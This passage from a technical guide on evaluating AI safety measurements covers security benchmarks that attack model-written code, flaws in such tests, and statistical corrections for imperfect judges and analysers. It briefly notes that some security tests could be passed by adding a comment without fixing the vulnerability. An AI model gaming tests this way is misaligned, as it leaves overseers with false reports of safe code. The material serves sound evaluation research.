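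The formula also assumes independent outputs, but evaluations often include several answers to the same task. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of outputs per task and ρ is the correlation between verdicts on the same task. With ten programs per task, as in Firouzi and Ghafari's data, and an assumed ρ of 0.3, the multiplier is 3.7, which raises the required sample from 345 unsafe outputs to about 1,280.

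Many published audits are much smaller. Sun and colleagues checked 40 programs. Lunghi and colleagues report that RiskyPy's judge of whether code works agreed with the majority vote of three experts on 83% of 30 programs (95% interval about 65% to 94%).

An evaluator can reduce the labelling needed by sampling more heavily from the unflagged outputs that a second tool scores as suspicious. This works if every output has a known chance of selection and the evaluator weights each label by the inverse of that chance.

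### Running code against attacks

For code, an evaluator can replace some of this reading with an attack. For example, if a program should serve files from only one folder, the evaluator can put a file containing a random string outside that folder and request it with a path such as `../../secret`. If the program returns the string, it has a path traversal vulnerability, regardless of how the code is written.

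Peng and colleagues' CWEval benchmark has 119 small tasks in five languages, covering 31 types of weakness. Each task has functional tests and separate security tests with hostile inputs. The security tests check how the program behaves when it runs, such as whether it finishes in time, reads memory it shouldn't, or alters protected data. Each task also has a secure solution, which must pass every test, and an insecure one, which must pass the functional tests but fail at least one security test.

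*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to whole web applications. Models implement each of its 28 specifications in 14 programming frameworks, for a total of 392 tasks. The benchmark starts each application in an isolated container, tests its functions, and then attacks it through the interface a user would have. Some tests also inspect what the application leaves behind, such as a database with unencrypted passwords. Security experts wrote the attacks and refined them on solutions written by models and by humans.

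An attack can show that a program is vulnerable but not that it is secure, because a different attack might succeed where the first failed. Vero and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper bound on security. Their attacks target an average of 3.3 types of weakness per specification and may not test every part of a program.

Yu and colleagues estimated how much their attacks missed. For 40 tasks, they wrote three variants of the attack, such as the same input in a different encoding. The variants broke 7.3% of the programs that had withstood the original. Some of the static analysers' apparent false alarms could therefore be correct warnings about programs that a different attack would break. But even if the 7.3% rate holds for all the tasks and the analysers had flagged every such program, their false-alarm rate would fall only from 27% to about 21%.

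von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2025), in *AutoBaxBuilder*, had a language model write new attacks for BaxBench's tasks, which lowered the upper bound further. Their system accepts an attack only if it succeeds on a vulnerable program and fails on a repaired copy. The model that makes the copy sees a description of the vulnerability but not the attack, so it can't tailor the repair to the test.

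Sometimes a program's output isn't enough to decide whether an attack worked. *DUALGAUGE* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes two programs that both return nothing and exit normally when someone requests a forbidden file. One rejects the path immediately, while the other tries to open the file and happens to fail. Only a record of the steps each program took shows the difference. The paper's system uses a language model to interpret that record, so the reference standard again depends on an LLM judge.

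An attack test may also fail to finish. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports such BaxBench results separately as "not assessed". Counting them as safe would lower the unsafe rate whenever a safety measure made programs crash or hang more often.

A patch that stops the known attack may still be a poor repair. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) tested three Claude models on repairing 112 historical bugs. Of the patches that stopped the known attack, between 33% and 44% failed the test the project's developers wrote for their own fix. A failure doesn't always mean the program was still exploitable. In one PHP bug, a function crashed when its arguments had mismatched types. A patch stopped the crash by rejecting every mixture of types, including some the function was supposed to accept.

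### Testing the tests

A test that runs code can still check the wrong thing. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) reviewed how seven earlier benchmarks test whether code is secure and inspected selected tests. In SALLM, a test of file deletion looked for an expected error message but didn't check that the protected file was still there. A test in SusVibes checked that the program called a particular defensive function. BaxBench's tests for a file-conversion task, by contrast, checked for the damage itself, including leaked secrets and overwritten files. The review was not a full audit, so these examples don't establish how common each kind of test is.

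The same researchers found worse problems in tests they had planned to reuse for their own benchmark. Many of these tests searched the source code for a keyword or an error message, so a model could pass by adding the right comment without fixing the vulnerability. In one security test, a single added comment line was enough. Security experts and a coding agent rewrote the tests for all 226 known vulnerabilities they had selected.

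Running the tests on programs whose status is known can catch such faults. The first four checks below come from Yu and colleagues, and the last from Wu, Ge and colleagues.

| Program | Correct result | What a wrong result reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Original vulnerable version | Works, attack succeeds | The attack misses the flaw |
| Developers' repaired version | Works, attack fails | The test raises false alarms |
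| A different secure solution | Works, attack fails | The test accepts only one kind of repair |
| Program that refuses every request | Fails the tests of function | Useless code can score as secure |
| Vulnerable version with the repair pasted in as comments | Attack succeeds | The test reads text, not behaviour |

All 145 of Yu and colleagues' tasks passed the first two checks, and 143 passed the third. Six needed stronger functional tests before they could pass the fourth. An empty program is another useful control. When Wu, Ge and colleagues ran a final check of 762 tasks, they found eight where an empty program passed at least one set of tests, mostly because the service couldn't start and so couldn't be attacked. They removed those tasks.

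When a test never reports a vulnerability, the programs may all be secure or the test may be broken, so the test itself needs checking. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), the researchers checked the tests they had modified. They read the code and logs to confirm any vulnerability a test reported, and if a test never reported one, they put the flaw it was meant to detect into a program and ran the test again.

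Even a well-checked benchmark may have few tests for a given weakness. Santos de Moura and colleagues ran CWEval on 380,800 programs from 32 models, but the programs all answered the same 119 tasks, and several types of weakness had only one or two tasks each. A fault in one of those tasks' tests would affect every model's result for that weakness, however many programs each model wrote.

### Why experts disagree

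No equivalent attack exists for most harmful text, and many code weaknesses lack a ready-made test. In these cases, the reference standard is a person's judgement, which depends on what that person thinks "unsafe" means. For example, a program that opens any file the user names is dangerous on a public web server but normal on a programmer's own computer. If the instructions don't say where the program will run, two competent reviewers can label it differently without either making a mistake.

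Reviewers may also lack information about the project's rules. In Yu and colleagues' benchmark, the task description and the surrounding file were enough to work out the security requirement in only 38 of the 145 tasks. In another 99, working it out also required code from elsewhere in the project, and in the remaining 8 even that was not enough. In one task, a page for amending patients' medical records looks protected if it checks only that the user has logged in, but another file shows that the user also needs a specific permission.

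Reviewers agree more when the question is narrow. Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers looked for one named weakness in each program and reached a kappa of 0.94, whereas the two engineers who labelled RiskyPy programs as secure or insecure agreed on 33 of 50. The two studies also used different programs and reviewers, so the wording of the question may not explain the whole gap. Patir and colleagues keep the question narrow by having each security test specify one attack and one effect the attack must not achieve, and they accept any defence that prevents that effect. Instructions for labelling text could name the intended reader and the level of detail that would make a reply dangerous, instead of asking labellers whether the reply is "harmful".

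Errors in the labels can seriously distort an analyser's measured accuracy. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are unsafe, and an analyser flags 80% of the unsafe outputs (its sensitivity) and 10% of the safe ones. Reviewers miss 10% of the unsafe outputs and wrongly label 5% of the safe ones unsafe, and their errors are independent of the analyser's. They label 135 outputs unsafe, 90 correctly and 45 wrongly. The analyser flags 72 of the 90 and about 4.5 of the 45, so its measured sensitivity is only 57%. The measured figure is too low mainly because the analyser correctly leaves about 40 of the 45 wrongly labelled outputs unflagged, and these count as misses.

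*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a correction for cases where the reviewers' own error rates are known. In the example, 7.65% of all outputs have both a flag and an unsafe label, and 9.35% have a flag and a safe label. Write x for the share of outputs that are unsafe and flagged, and y for the share that are safe and flagged. Then

0.90x + 0.05y = 7.65%

0.10x + 0.95y = 9.35%

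The solution is x = 8% and y = 9%. The true unsafe rate, which can also be calculated from the reviewers' error rates, is 10%. The correction therefore recovers the analyser's true sensitivity, 8 out of 10, and its true false-alarm rate, 9 out of 90. It works only if the reviewers and the tool make their errors independently. If both tend to overlook the same subtle flaws, those flaws go uncounted and the tool's measured sensitivity can be too high.

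### Estimating errors without a reference standard

Latent-class methods try to estimate a tool's errors without true labels. In 1980, Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed that applying two tests to two populations can be enough to do this. In a safety evaluation, two analysers would each score the same two groups of outputs, one with a higher rate of unsafe outputs than the other.

Each output falls into one of four categories: flagged by both tools, by the first only, by the second only, or by neither. The four shares add up to 100%, so each group supplies three independent figures, and two groups supply six. There are also six unknowns, namely the unsafe rate in each group and the sensitivity and false-alarm rate of each tool. One of the equations for each group is

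share flagged by both = s₁s₂θ + f₁f₂(1 − θ)

where the subscripts 1 and 2 denote the tools. Solving all six equations gives the unknowns, provided that each tool flags unsafe outputs more often than safe ones.

Multiplying s₁ by s₂ is valid only if the tools miss unsafe outputs independently, and multiplying f₁ by f₂ is valid only if they raise false alarms independently. Firouzi and Ghafari's labelled programs can be used to test this for CodeQL and Semgrep. The two tools caught the same 126 of the 421 vulnerable programs, when independent errors would have produced an overlap of about 77. They also wrongly flagged the same 40 safe programs, compared with about 23 expected under independence.

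The effect on the estimates is severe. Suppose the first group is these programs, and the second is a large set with the same patterns of error but only 10% vulnerable. Solving Hui and Walter's equations for the two groups gives these results:

| | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe rate, first group | 39% | 18% |
| Unsafe rate, second group | 10% | 9% |
| CodeQL sensitivity | 34% | 79% |
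| Semgrep sensitivity | 54% | 97% |
| CodeQL false-alarm rate | 11% | 7% |
| Semgrep false-alarm rate | 32% | 28% |

The method treats the vulnerabilities that both tools tend to miss as safe code, which makes two weak tools look good and reduces a 29-point difference between the groups to 9 points. The mistake doesn't show up in the data, because six unknowns can fit six figures exactly even when the method is wrong.

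The method also assumes that each tool has the same error rates in both groups. Using outputs from before and after a safety measure as the two groups therefore rules out, by assumption, the differential error that the audit is supposed to find. Suppose two tools do make independent errors, each with a sensitivity of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. A safety measure leaves the true unsafe rate at 40% but lowers both sensitivities to 40%. The equations then give an unsafe rate of 15% before the measure and 8% after it, so the measure appears to cut the unsafe rate by about half when it has not changed it.

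Comparing groups from the same system, such as two topics, avoids that mistake, but a tool's sensitivity can also vary by topic. Adding a third tool gives 14 figures from which to estimate 8 unknowns, and a poor fit can then show that an assumption is wrong. But adding more LLM judges may provide little independent evidence. *CWE-bench* (2026) cites work showing that such judges can agree with one another while disagreeing with checks that run the code.

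A related approach is to have one language model judge each item several times. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) models the correlation between these repeated answers instead of assuming independence. The method still requires J to be above zero, and its estimates depend on how far above zero J is. The smallest model tested wrongly accepted 79% of the items it should have rejected and had a J of only 0.09. Repetition can reveal items on which a model's answers vary, but if the model passes a harmful reply every time, its answers look the same as those for a harmless one.

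## Correcting a reported improvement with measured error rates

An evaluator who has measured an analyser's sensitivity and false-alarm rate can work backwards from the reported rate to the true one. The reported rate is p = f + (s − f)θ. Subtracting f from both sides and dividing by s − f gives

θ = (p − f) / (s − f)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, in 1978 for medical screening tests. Subtracting f removes the rate the tool would report if the true rate were zero, and dividing by s − f, which is Youden's J, undoes the shrinkage. The formula fails if s equals f, because the tool then flags the same share of outputs whatever the true rate is.

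To compare two groups, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, correct each group with its own error rates and then subtract. With 0 for before a safety measure and 1 for after, the corrected drop is

θ₀ − θ₁ = (p₀ − f₀)/J₀ − (p₁ − f₁)/J₁

### A worked example

In this invented example, an LLM judge scores 10,000 replies from a model before safety training and 10,000 after it. It flags 38% of the first set and 16% of the second, a reported drop of 22 points. Reviewers label another 500 randomly chosen replies from each version, and the judge scores those too.

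| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled unsafe | 200 | 100 |
| of which flagged | 160 | 60 |
| Labelled safe | 300 | 400 |
| of which flagged | 30 | 20 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 5% |
| Youden's J | 0.70 | 0.55 |

The corrected rate is (0.38 − 0.10)/0.70 = 40% before training and (0.16 − 0.05)/0.55 = 20% after it, so the corrected drop is 20 points. The fall in sensitivity made the training look more effective than it was, but the shrinkage nearly cancelled this out.

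The interval has to allow for chance in the flagged share and in both measured error rates. If the judge scored n outputs, and reviewers labelled m unsafe and r safe ones, the variance of a corrected rate is approximately

[ p(1 − p)/n + θ²·s(1 − s)/m + (1 − θ)²·f(1 − f)/r ] / J²

This gives a standard error of 2.3 points before training and 2.5 points after. The standard error of the difference is √(2.3² + 2.5²), or 3.4 points, and the 95% interval for the drop runs from 13.4 to 26.6 points. The raw flags give a much narrower interval, 20.8 to 23.2 points, because that calculation treats the judge as perfect. More than 90% of the variance in the corrected rates comes from the limited number of labels, so scoring another 10,000 replies would barely narrow the interval.

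### Low J and impossible estimates

Dividing by J multiplies every error in p and f by 1/J, so the standard error also grows by 1/J and the variance by 1/J². The variance doubles at a J of 0.70. It grows 19-fold at 0.23, CodeQL's value in Firouzi and Ghafari's study, and about 156-fold at 0.08.

The correction can also produce a rate below zero, if the tool flags fewer outputs than its measured false-alarm rate predicts for an entirely safe set, or above 100%, if it flags more than its measured sensitivity predicts for an entirely unsafe set.

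A corrected rate sometimes falls below zero only by chance. Edwards and colleagues corrected the results of a rapid HIV test in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive. In an earlier validation study, the test had wrongly flagged one of 32 uninfected people. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. If the validation study had found two false positives instead of one, the estimate would have been negative. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had this problem when it checked whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue, one of the judge's two error rates was estimated from three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

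If an estimated rate is negative but its interval extends well above zero, an evaluator can report the interval cut off at zero, as Lee and colleagues do. In a comparison, it is better to subtract the two rates before cutting anything off, because raising every negative "after" rate to zero makes those rates too high on average and hides part of the improvement.

If a corrected rate is impossible, such as a negative one, and chance can't explain it, the error rates don't fit the outputs and the evaluator needs new labels. In the study by Dai and colleagues, CodeQL flagged about 1% of GPT-4o's programs on BigCodeBench. With the error rates from Firouzi and Ghafari's data on code from the same model, the corrected rate would be (0.01 − 0.11)/0.23, or −43%. With thousands of programs scored, chance can't explain a rate that far below zero.

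The correction also fails when a tool flags nothing, because p is then zero and the estimate can't be higher than zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an LLM judge that flagged nothing in a set of conversations with transaction agents, although people confirmed 23 defects in them.

### Lee and colleagues' interval and label allocation

The simple variance formula is unreliable in small audits. If reviewers label 30 safe outputs and the judge flags none of them, the measured f is zero, and the formula gives that estimate zero variance. Lee and colleagues instead use an adjusted interval from earlier work on disease prevalence. They add one imaginary flagged output and one imaginary unflagged output to each labelled group, and about two of each to the main set, then shift the centre of the interval slightly.

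They tested it in simulations with 1,000 scored answers and 200 labelled ones. The simulated judge accepted 90% of correct answers and rejected 70% of wrong ones. Their interval contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time, whatever that accuracy was. The interval from raw verdicts almost never contained it, except when the true accuracy was one of a few values. On real data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, the adjusted intervals contained the true win rates of six models in 95% to 99% of random splits. However, these intervals were 18 to 27 points wide.

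The evaluator can narrow the interval by choosing how many outputs of each kind to label. Rewritten for flags, Lee and colleagues' rule for a fairly accurate judge is

safe labels / unsafe labels ≈ ((1 − p)/p) · √(f/(1 − s))

They first label about ten outputs of each kind to get rough values of s and f. For the model after safety training in the worked example, the rule gives about 1.9 safe labels for each unsafe one, compared with four in the random sample. But an evaluator rarely knows which outputs are unsafe before labelling them, so the rule is easiest to follow with an existing labelled collection.

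Lee and colleagues also ask when the judge is worth using, since a random labelled sample already gives an estimate. In the example, reviewers found 40% of the first 500 replies unsafe and 20% of the second 500. Those labels alone give a drop of 20 points, with an interval from 14.5 to 25.5. The interval from the Rogan–Gladen correction is wider, so using the judge's 20,000 verdicts made the result less precise.

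For a judge that is equally accurate on safe and unsafe outputs, the Rogan–Gladen correction can beat the labels alone only if J is above about 0.71 and the true rate is not too close to 0 or 100%. Even with a judge that is right 90% of the time on both kinds (J = 0.80), the correction does worse than the labels alone when fewer than 17% of outputs are unsafe. This is a serious limitation in safety work, where low unsafe rates are common. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tried on Chatbot Arena met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges. GPT-4.1-mini met it on the AlpacaEval benchmark.

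### Starting from the labels

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) avoids the division by J. It starts from the share of labelled outputs that reviewers found unsafe, then adjusts it with the judge's verdicts on the unlabelled outputs. In the version called PPI++,

θ = (unsafe share of the labelled sample) + λ · (p on unlabelled outputs − p on labelled outputs)

Suppose reviewers find 40% of a random sample unsafe, and the judge flags 41% of that sample but only 38% of the unlabelled replies. The sample probably contains slightly more unsafe replies than the full set, so the estimate should come down. The weight λ sets how far. At λ = 0, the method ignores the judge, and at λ = 1 it is the original PPI. When unlabelled outputs far outnumber labelled ones, the best weight is

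λ = J·θ(1 − θ) / (p(1 − p))

This is 0.71 before training for the judge in the example, so the estimate drops by 0.71 × 3, or about 2 points, to 38%. As J approaches zero, so does λ, and the method relies more on the labels instead of magnifying their errors.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that for yes-or-no verdicts PPI++ is equivalent, in large samples, to a more familiar calculation, which finds the unsafe share separately among flagged and unflagged labelled outputs, then weights each share by the size of its group in the full evaluation. The earlier audit of 1,000 outputs, which estimated an unsafe rate of 21%, used this calculation.

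Each method estimates the drop in the worked example as follows.

| Method | Estimated drop | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw flags | 22 points | 20.8 to 23.2 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | 20 points | 13.4 to 26.6 |
| Labels alone | 20 points | 14.5 to 25.5 |
| PPI++ | 20 points | 15.8 to 24.2 |

Chen and colleagues prove that, when the labelled sample is random, even the original PPI has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and that no standard estimator beats a well-tuned PPI++ in large samples. In simulations with 2,000 items and a judge whose J was 0.2, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.

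They also tested the methods on real votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with 414 to 494 comparisons for each pair and 10% of the votes used as labels. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++, 35 to 44 for PPI and 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen, nearly the whole range from 0 to 100%. But by the usual formula, the 41 to 49 labels alone would give intervals about 24 to 26 points wide. The judges, whose J values ranged from 0.14 to 0.46, seem to have added little or no precision.

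The Rogan–Gladen correction needs only s and f, so it still works if the labelled collection contains a different share of unsafe outputs from the set being evaluated, provided the judge's error rates are the same on both. PPI++ needs labels from a random sample of the set being evaluated, or weights that make up for uneven sampling. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, Rogan–Gladen was the only one of five methods that stayed unbiased when the share changed.

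### How many labels a judge can save

The gain from PPI++ depends on the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the labels, which is

R² = J²·θ(1 − θ) / (p(1 − p))

With unlimited unlabelled outputs, each label gives as much precision as 1/(1 − R²) labels used alone. In the worked example, R² is 0.50 before training and 0.36 after it, so each label is equivalent to about 2.0 labels before training and 1.6 after.

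Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests that a judge is worthwhile when R² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use when R² is below 0.2. The estimate of λ is noisy when there are few labels, so Arawjo's software package, evalstats, pulls it towards a more stable value. The package reports no statistics when there are fewer than 15 labels.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method that removes the judge's bias can cut the number of labels needed by more than half, however many outputs the judge scores. The result covers yes-or-no scores, including safety scores, and assumes a random labelled sample. A slightly weaker version holds for judges that score on a continuous scale.

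In a safety evaluation, the model's "accuracy" is the share of its outputs that are safe. If a model is safe 98% of the time, a judge has to be right more than 98% of the time for the limit not to apply, so more than half of its flags must be correct. More generally, by the formula for R², the fraction of labels saved can't exceed the judge's precision for any judge with J above zero. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people judged about one in five of StrongREJECT's flags to be correct, so using StrongREJECT on those replies could have saved at most about a fifth of the labels.

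Actual savings are usually smaller than the limit. Dorner and colleagues tested judges on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, and MT-Bench, which tests conversation. Using a judge more than doubled the value of the labels only when the judge was a leading model and the model it evaluated was much weaker.

Even a judge with high agreement needs correction. One that agrees with the truth 90% of the time can still overestimate the rate by up to 10 percentage points for one model and underestimate it by up to 10 for another. Without further information, it can reliably rank two models only if their rates differ by more than 20 points.

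### One set of labels for two models

Rogan–Gladen needs only s and f, so an evaluator might measure them once and use them for every model. Fiedler tested the case where the judge's error rates differ between the two models.

If the "before" error rates are used to correct the "after" rate, the result is off by

[ θ₁(s₁ − s₀) + (1 − θ₁)(f₁ − f₀) ] / J₀

The part in square brackets is the effect of differential error on the reported rate. The correction divides this effect by J, which enlarges it. In the worked example, the result is −0.08/0.70, or −11 points. The "after" rate therefore appears to be 8.6% instead of 20%, and the drop appears to be 31 points, with an interval from 28 to 35. That interval is about half as wide as the one from separate error rates, and it excludes the true drop. PPI++ does not avoid this problem. Fiedler shows that when PPI++ uses another model's labels, the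 only weight that removes the bias is 1/J, which makes the method equivalent to Rogan–Gladen.

Fiedler simulated two models whose true accuracy differed by 5 points. In one series, the judge's J varied but was always 0.05 higher for the second model. Even at moderate values of J, the intervals from shared labels contained the true gap less often than they should, and this got worse as J fell. In the other series, J was 0.3 for the first model and rose from 0.3 to 0.6 for the second. When the two J values were equal, the raw verdicts missed most of the gap, because a J of 0.3 shrinks 5 points to 1.5. By the time they differed by 0.3, the correction from shared labels was further from the truth than the raw verdicts. PPI++ with separate labels stayed reliable in both series.

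The real data came from MMLU-Pro, the source of the biology questions described earlier. Mistral Large read each model's reasoning, with the final answer removed, and judged whether it led to the correct answer. Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing. The estimated differences in accuracy below are Gemma 3 12B minus Qwen 2.5 7B, in percentage points with 95% intervals.

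| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's labels for both | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate labels | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) | +14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |

In biology, the comparison already had the wrong sign, and the shared correction made the error much larger. The judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Because the correction used Qwen's rate for Gemma, it counted Gemma's rejected correct answers as wrong, then magnified the shortfall by dividing by Qwen's J of 0.38. It put Gemma's accuracy at 24%, when the true figure was 77%. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also gave the wrong sign.

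Separate labels removed the confident error, but the Rogan–Gladen interval was more than 100 points wide because the judge's J on Gemma's answers was only 0.09. With the same total number of labels as the shared correction, PPI++ got the sign of the difference right but overestimated its size. With twice as many labels, it estimated +14.2, and its interval still excluded the true difference. Every estimate came from a single random split of the questions, so an unlucky set of labels may explain some of these results.

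Fiedler proposes two checks before trusting a corrected comparison. J should be high enough for each model, and the difference in J between the models should be close to zero, with an interval reported for both figures. Biology failed both checks. J on Gemma's answers had an interval from −0.06 to 0.25, and it was 0.29 lower than on Qwen's (0.13 to 0.46). In law, Mistral Large overestimated both models' accuracy by 39 points, but the errors cancelled and the raw difference was almost exactly right. J was only 0.14 and 0.18 for the two models, a sign that this was luck.

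Passing the second check is weak evidence that the shared correction is right. In mathematics, J was 0.40 for one model and 0.52 for the other, and the interval for the difference included zero, yet the shared correction gave a wrong result with high confidence. With about 430 labelled questions per model, the interval was 0.27 wide, so it could not rule out a large difference. Fiedler therefore treats an interval that includes zero as necessary but not sufficient for using the shared correction.

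Correcting one system's reported rate with another system's error rates can produce a large error even when their J values are equal, because sensitivity and the false-alarm rate can rise together. Both systems in the example from Chouldechova and colleagues had a J of 0.60, but correcting the second system's reported rate with the first system's error rates gives 73%, when the true rate is 50%. An evaluator should compare the systems' s and f values as well as J.

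These checks need labels from both models, which removes most of the saving from sharing them. Fiedler recommends stating whether the labels were shared, how many there were and which sources of random variation the interval covers. The study's intervals come from a bootstrap, which recalculates the result many times on random resamples of the data. It resamples the labelled and test sets separately and keeps the two models' answers to each question together. When the checks fail, Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than looking for the method that gives the most favourable answer.

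### The correction in a published comparison

Crayton used a separate error rate for each prompt in the study of unsupported claims described earlier. The automatic pipeline flagged such claims in 39.7% of replies to a neutral follow-up prompt and 51.0% of replies to a prompt that insisted the thing existed, a rise of 11.3 points. To measure the pipeline's errors, Crayton compared it with a reference rater on 48 replies per prompt. The pipeline missed none of the reference rater's positives, but it wrongly flagged 1 of 25 negatives under the neutral prompt and 5 of 28 under the insistent one.

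After correction, the rates were 37.2% and 40.3%, and the rise shrank to 3.2 points. The interval was wide, from −14.6 to 19.7, partly because the false-alarm rates were estimated from so few replies. The calculation also allowed for the possibility that the pipeline's true sensitivity was below 100%. When the reference rater scored all 300 pairs of replies directly, the rise was 7.0 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 11.8. Crayton therefore does not treat the corrected figure as a finding and recommends rating the actual pairs when resources allow.

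### Correcting static analysers' results

Benchmarks publish error rates for many static analysers, but using those rates in the formula can give a wrong correction if the analyser performs differently on model-written code. Yu and colleagues' queries had a J of 0.70 on the original projects' code but only 0.33 on model-written programs. Suppose a safety measure lowers the share of vulnerable model-written programs from 50% to 40%. The queries would flag 43.5% of programs before the measure and 40.2% after it. Correcting these figures with the error rates from the original code gives 43.6% and 38.9%, a fall of 4.7 points instead of 10. Both corrected rates look plausible, so the evaluator could not detect the error from the result alone.

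Labels from the right programs can also mislead if the sample is unrepresentative. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that when a labeller makes more mistakes on riskier or more widely seen content, error rates from a convenient validation set will produce the wrong correction. A validation set of short, tidy programs could cause the same problem for code.

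Even well-measured error rates are of little use when J is low. Suppose the worked example had the same numbers of outputs and labels but used CodeQL instead of the judge, with a sensitivity of 34% and a false-alarm rate of 11%. For the same true drop of 20 points, the Rogan–Gladen interval would run from roughly 0 to 40 points. The labels alone would give the drop to within 5.5 points either way, and PPI++ would narrow that only to about 5.3. In Firouzi and Ghafari's data, CodeQL's R² is 0.08, well below Arawjo's minimum.

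The formula gives meaningless results when J is close to zero, as it is for Semgrep and Bandit on three benchmarks in Lunghi and colleagues' data. On RiskyPy, Steering cut the flagged share of DeepSeek's working programs to 31%. Correcting that figure with the tools' original error rates gives (0.31 − 0.86)/0.08, or about −690%. On SecEvalPlus, where J was 0.02, an error of one percentage point in the flagged share would shift the corrected rate by 50 points.

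A static analyser that suits its tasks can still save a lot of labelling. If the error rates that Bhatt and colleagues measured for CyberSecEval's rules hold across that benchmark, J is about 0.77 and R² about 0.65. Each labelled program would then improve the estimate as much as nearly three would without the analyser.

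## Bounding an improvement when the error rates are uncertain

The Rogan–Gladen correction needs a single value for each error rate, but an evaluator may know only that a tool catches between 30% and 40% of unsafe outputs. With *partial identification*, the evaluator instead reports every improvement that fits both the data and these limits. Unlike a confidence interval, the resulting range doesn't shrink to a point as the test grows.

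The method comes from econometrics. A survey of the field, *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), credits a 1995 paper by Horowitz and Manski with showing what can still be learned from corrupted data. Manski and Molinari (2020) used the method in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*. They assumed that positive tests were always right, that negative tests were right 60% to 90% of the time, and that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people. On those assumptions, between 0.1% and 51.7% of people in Illinois had caught the virus by 6 April 2020. Even a range that wide can rule out some values. In Italy, 12.5% of confirmed cases had died, but the method put the death rate among everyone infected at no more than 8.6%.

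Manski and Molinari contrast this with the usual sensitivity analysis, which repeats a calculation under several strong assumptions. Often none of those assumptions is realistic, so the range of answers may not include the true value.

### Why some limit on error is necessary

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that, without any limit on a tool's errors, its flags are compatible with every unsafe rate from 0 to 100%. The tool might flag safe and unsafe outputs at the same rate, in which case the flagged share carries no information about how many are unsafe. Assuming that the tool flags unsafe outputs at least as often as safe ones doesn't help, because the two rates could still be equal. Adding more judges doesn't help either if their errors may be related.

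Even one limit on each kind of error makes a difference. If sensitivity is at least a, and the false-alarm rate is at most c, then

(p − c) / (1 − c) ≤ θ ≤ p / a

The lower limit applies if the tool catches every unsafe output and raises as many false alarms as allowed. The upper limit applies if it raises no false alarms and misses as many unsafe outputs as allowed.

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer tried this method on 1,000 text responses, 65% of which experts had judged toxic. GPT-4 flagged 56.2% as toxic, with a sensitivity of 79.5% and a false-alarm rate of 12.9%. Assuming that its sensitivity is at least 79.5% and its false-alarm rate at most 12.9%, the toxic rate is between 49.7% and 70.7%. Because both figures were estimates, the researchers also repeated the calculation with cautious values taken from confidence limits, which widened the range to between 46.8% and 74.4%.

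### A worked example

Suppose a static analyser flags 20% of programs before a safety measure and 15% after it. Based on earlier checks, the evaluator believes the analyser's sensitivity is between 0.30 and 0.40 and its false-alarm rate is between 0.08 and 0.12. CodeQL's rates in Firouzi and Ghafari's study, 0.34 and 0.11, fall within these ranges.

If the error rates are the same before and after, the true drop is the reported drop divided by J. J is at most 0.40 − 0.08 = 0.32 and at least 0.30 − 0.12 = 0.18, so the true drop is between 0.05/0.32, or about 16 percentage points, and 0.05/0.18, or about 28 percentage points. The evaluator can therefore conclude that there was an improvement, but not exactly how large it was.

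If the error rates may differ, each unsafe rate needs its own range. The corrected rate, (p − f)/(s − f), is lowest when s and f are both at their upper limits and highest when both are at their lower limits.

| | Lowest (s = 0.40, f = 0.12) | Highest (s = 0.30, f = 0.08) |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe rate before | 28.6% | 54.5% |
| Unsafe rate after | 10.7% | 31.8% |

The drop could be as large as 54.5 − 10.7, or about 44 points. It could also be 28.6 − 31.8, or about −3 points, which would mean the code had become slightly less safe. The same flags and limits on error therefore no longer show whether the code became safer.

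An evaluator may have good reason to hold only one of the two error rates constant. In this example, holding either one constant is enough to determine the direction of the change.

| Assumption | Smallest drop | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|
| Neither rate changed | 16 points | 28 points |
| Only sensitivity may have changed | 6 points | 34 points |
| Only the false-alarm rate may have changed | 7 points | 38 points |
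| Both may have changed | −3 points | 44 points |
| Both may have changed; s at least 0.30 and f at most 0.12, with no other limits | −41 points | 63 points |

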